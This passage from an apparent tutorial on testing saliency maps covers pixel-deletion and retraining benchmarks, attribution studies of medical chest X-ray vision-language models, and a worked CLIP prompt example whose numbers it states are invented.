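| No pixels removed | 84.54% | 66.65% |
| Random ranking | 68.37% | 38.12% |
| Edge detector | 69.58% | 44.33% |
| Simple gradient, signed | 78.36% | 56.08% |
| SmoothGrad, signed | 83.14% | 65.02% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 8.34% | 12.40% |

The simple gradient did worse than a random ranking, partly because Hooker and colleagues ranked signed derivatives, which puts the most strongly negative ones last. When they squared the derivatives first, which gives the same order as absolute values, the simple gradient did slightly better than random.

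SmoothGrad-Squared squares the derivatives of each noisy copy before averaging them, so positive and negative values don't cancel. The average of the squares equals the square of the average plus the variance, so this method highlights pixels whose derivatives are large or fluctuate a lot. A method that measures only the variance did about as well. This complicates the noise step in our procedure, because a derivative that swings widely between nearly identical images may still belong to an informative pixel, even though its value at one image poorly predicts its value at the others.

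*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that a retrained network can use the positions of the missing pixels as a clue. If a map traces a dog and we remove those pixels, a dog-shaped hole remains. A random ranking doesn't leave this hole, which may be one reason it is hard to beat.

Hooker and colleagues also show that deletion tests with and without retraining can disagree, using an artificial dataset in which only four of 16 inputs carry information about the class. When they removed the 12 uninformative inputs first, accuracy soon fell without retraining, but with retraining it didn't fall until they reached the informative four. The original linear model did depend on the uninformative inputs, which were distractors because all 16 inputs shared the same interference. The early fall therefore correctly reflected the model's dependence, although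 Hooker and colleagues treat it as a false result. Remove and Retrain, the test with retraining, correctly showed which inputs carried information about the class.

To explain one network, then, we should delete parts of the input without retraining, but control for how unusual the altered images look. We can cover a small region, try two different fills, and compare the result with that of covering an equally large region elsewhere. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) used these controls in *Attention Without Grounding* to test CheXagent, a model that answers questions about chest X-rays. On one dataset, covering the area that radiologists had marked with a grey square reduced the model's preference for its answer by 0.568 more than covering a random area. With blur instead of grey, the difference was 0.692, so the grey fill hadn't caused the effect. On a second dataset, the difference was only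 0.038 and not significant.

We also need to check that the model uses the image at all. Sadanandan and Behzadan covered 256 patches of each X-ray one by one and compared the effects with the model's attention map. LLaVA-RAD, another medical model, gave the same answer 99.1% of the time without the image, and covering patches had almost no effect, so its positive correlation of 0.137 meant very little. MedGemma did use the image, but the correlation between its Integrated Gradients maps and the size of each patch's effect was between −0.21 and −0.28, so patches that were brighter on the maps tended to matter less.

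### X-rays where the marked region drives the answer

When a heatmap misses the region that an expert marked, either the map is wrong or the model used something else. Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, tried to rule out the second possibility before testing any maps. They asked six models yes-or-no questions such as whether an X-ray showed signs of a given disease, and kept a case only if it passed three checks:

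1. The model answered correctly.
2. The answer flipped when an image-editing model removed the sign of disease from the marked region.
3. The answer stayed the same when they edited the area outside the region.

The edits look like real X-rays, which reduces the problem of unnatural images. The filter left 3,940 cases, 1,880 of them with direct answers and the rest with step-by-step reasoning. The filter is strict, and for one model only 2.3% of the direct-answer cases passed, so the results apply to a small and unusually clear selection.

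Xiong and colleagues then drew a box around each map's highlighted area and measured its overlap with the marked region (shared area over combined area). These are averages for direct answers, first with one brightness threshold for every method and then with a threshold tuned for each method and model on separate questions:

| Method | Overlap, fixed threshold | Overlap, tuned threshold |
|---|---|---|
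| Attention head | 14.0% | 25.3% |
| Integrated Gradients | 13.2% | 26.4% |
| Occlusion | 20.4% | 25.8% |
| MedFocus | 37.9% | no threshold |

Tuning moved Integrated Gradients from last to first among the three older methods, so a ranking can depend on a setting unrelated to the network. A useless map can also score well on overlap. On one of the three datasets, gradient-weighted attention scored 39.2%, well above occlusion's 22.2%. Its boxes contained almost all of the marked region, but the region made up only 39% of the boxes' area, so the boxes probably covered most of the X-ray.

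MedFocus, Xiong and colleagues' own method, blacks out each of 11 parts of the chest, such as the left lung or the heart, and some combinations of them. It then picks the part or combination whose removal most lowers the probability of the model's answer. Its largest lead was on the dataset that supplied its list of chest parts, where it scored 54.3%. On another dataset, it scored 14.9%, compared with 13.6% for occlusion. Its advantage may therefore come partly from using regions already shaped like the likely answers.

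This study is the best evidence here that heatmaps can fail even when the model uses the right region. But the 11 existing methods it tested didn't include the simple gradient map. The filter also relies on large edits, so a map could describe the effect of tiny changes perfectly and still do badly.

### A worked prompt test

Suppose a photograph shows a dog and a cat on a lawn. We draw a simple gradient map of CLIP's score for "a dog" and another for "a cat", and measure the share of each map's total brightness that falls on each animal. The numbers in this example are invented.

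| | Share on the dog | Share on the cat |
|---|---|---|
| "A dog", no smoothing | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| "A cat", no smoothing | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| "A dog", smoothed | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| "A cat", smoothed | 0.18 | 0.50 |

The prompt effect is how much more brightness each animal gets from its own prompt than from the other one. Without smoothing it is

(0.30 − 0.27) + (0.29 − 0.28) = 0.03 + 0.01 = 0.04

and with smoothing it is

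(0.55 − 0.18) + (0.50 − 0.15) = 0.37 + 0.35 = 0.72

Whatever the two maps share cancels, so if a map does not change with the prompt, the effect is exactly zero, even if the dog is much larger or more striking than the cat. The effect reaches its maximum of 2 when all the brightness moves from one animal to the other. A negative effect means the brightness moved the wrong way.

We can again use paraphrases to judge whether 0.04 or 0.72 is large. Replacing "a cat" in the calculation with "a photo of a dog" should give an effect near zero, and we can repeat this with other paraphrases of both prompts. We can then repeat the calculation 20 times with the original two prompts, giving the image encoder new random weights each time. We leave the text encoder unchanged so that the prompts keep their embeddings.

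| | No smoothing | Smoothed |
|---|---|---|
| "A dog" against "a cat" | 0.04 | 0.72 |
| Largest effect, in either direction, among paraphrases | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Largest effect, in either direction, among 20 random networks | 0.06 | 0.25 |

The effect of 0.04 is slightly larger than the paraphrases produce, but an untrained network can produce a larger one by chance, so 0.04 isn't good evidence of content tracking. The effect of 0.72 is well above both controls. If the trained network were no different from the random ones, it would have the largest effect of the 21 networks only about 5% of the time.

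Smoothing can make the controls more variable too. Speckle spreads over thousands of pixels, so each animal's share of the saliency stays close to its share of the area. A smoothed map may have only a few soft patches, and by chance one may fall on the dog for one prompt and on the cat for the other. We therefore have to smooth the paraphrase maps and the random networks' maps in exactly the same way before comparing these controls with 0.72.

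We should also choose the amount of smoothing before seeing the results. Suppose each setting has a 5% chance of giving an impressive effect by luck. If we try ten independent settings and report the best, the chance that at least one looks impressive is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. In practice the results would be related, which lowers the chance, though usually not as far as 5%. If we can't choose the amount in advance, we can choose it using other photographs, or pick the best setting for each random network too.

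The test needs many photographs with the animals in different positions, because in a single photograph CLIP might respond to the left side of the lawn for reasons unrelated to dogs. In each photograph, we should also cover the cat and check that the score for "a cat" falls further than the score for "a dog", and further than it does when we cover an equally large piece of lawn. If the scores respond this way but the map doesn't move, the map has missed something that the model uses.

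Even if the effect of 0.72 were convincing, it would apply only to the smoothed map. The unsmoothed map's effect of 0.04 would still be little evidence that this map follows the prompt.
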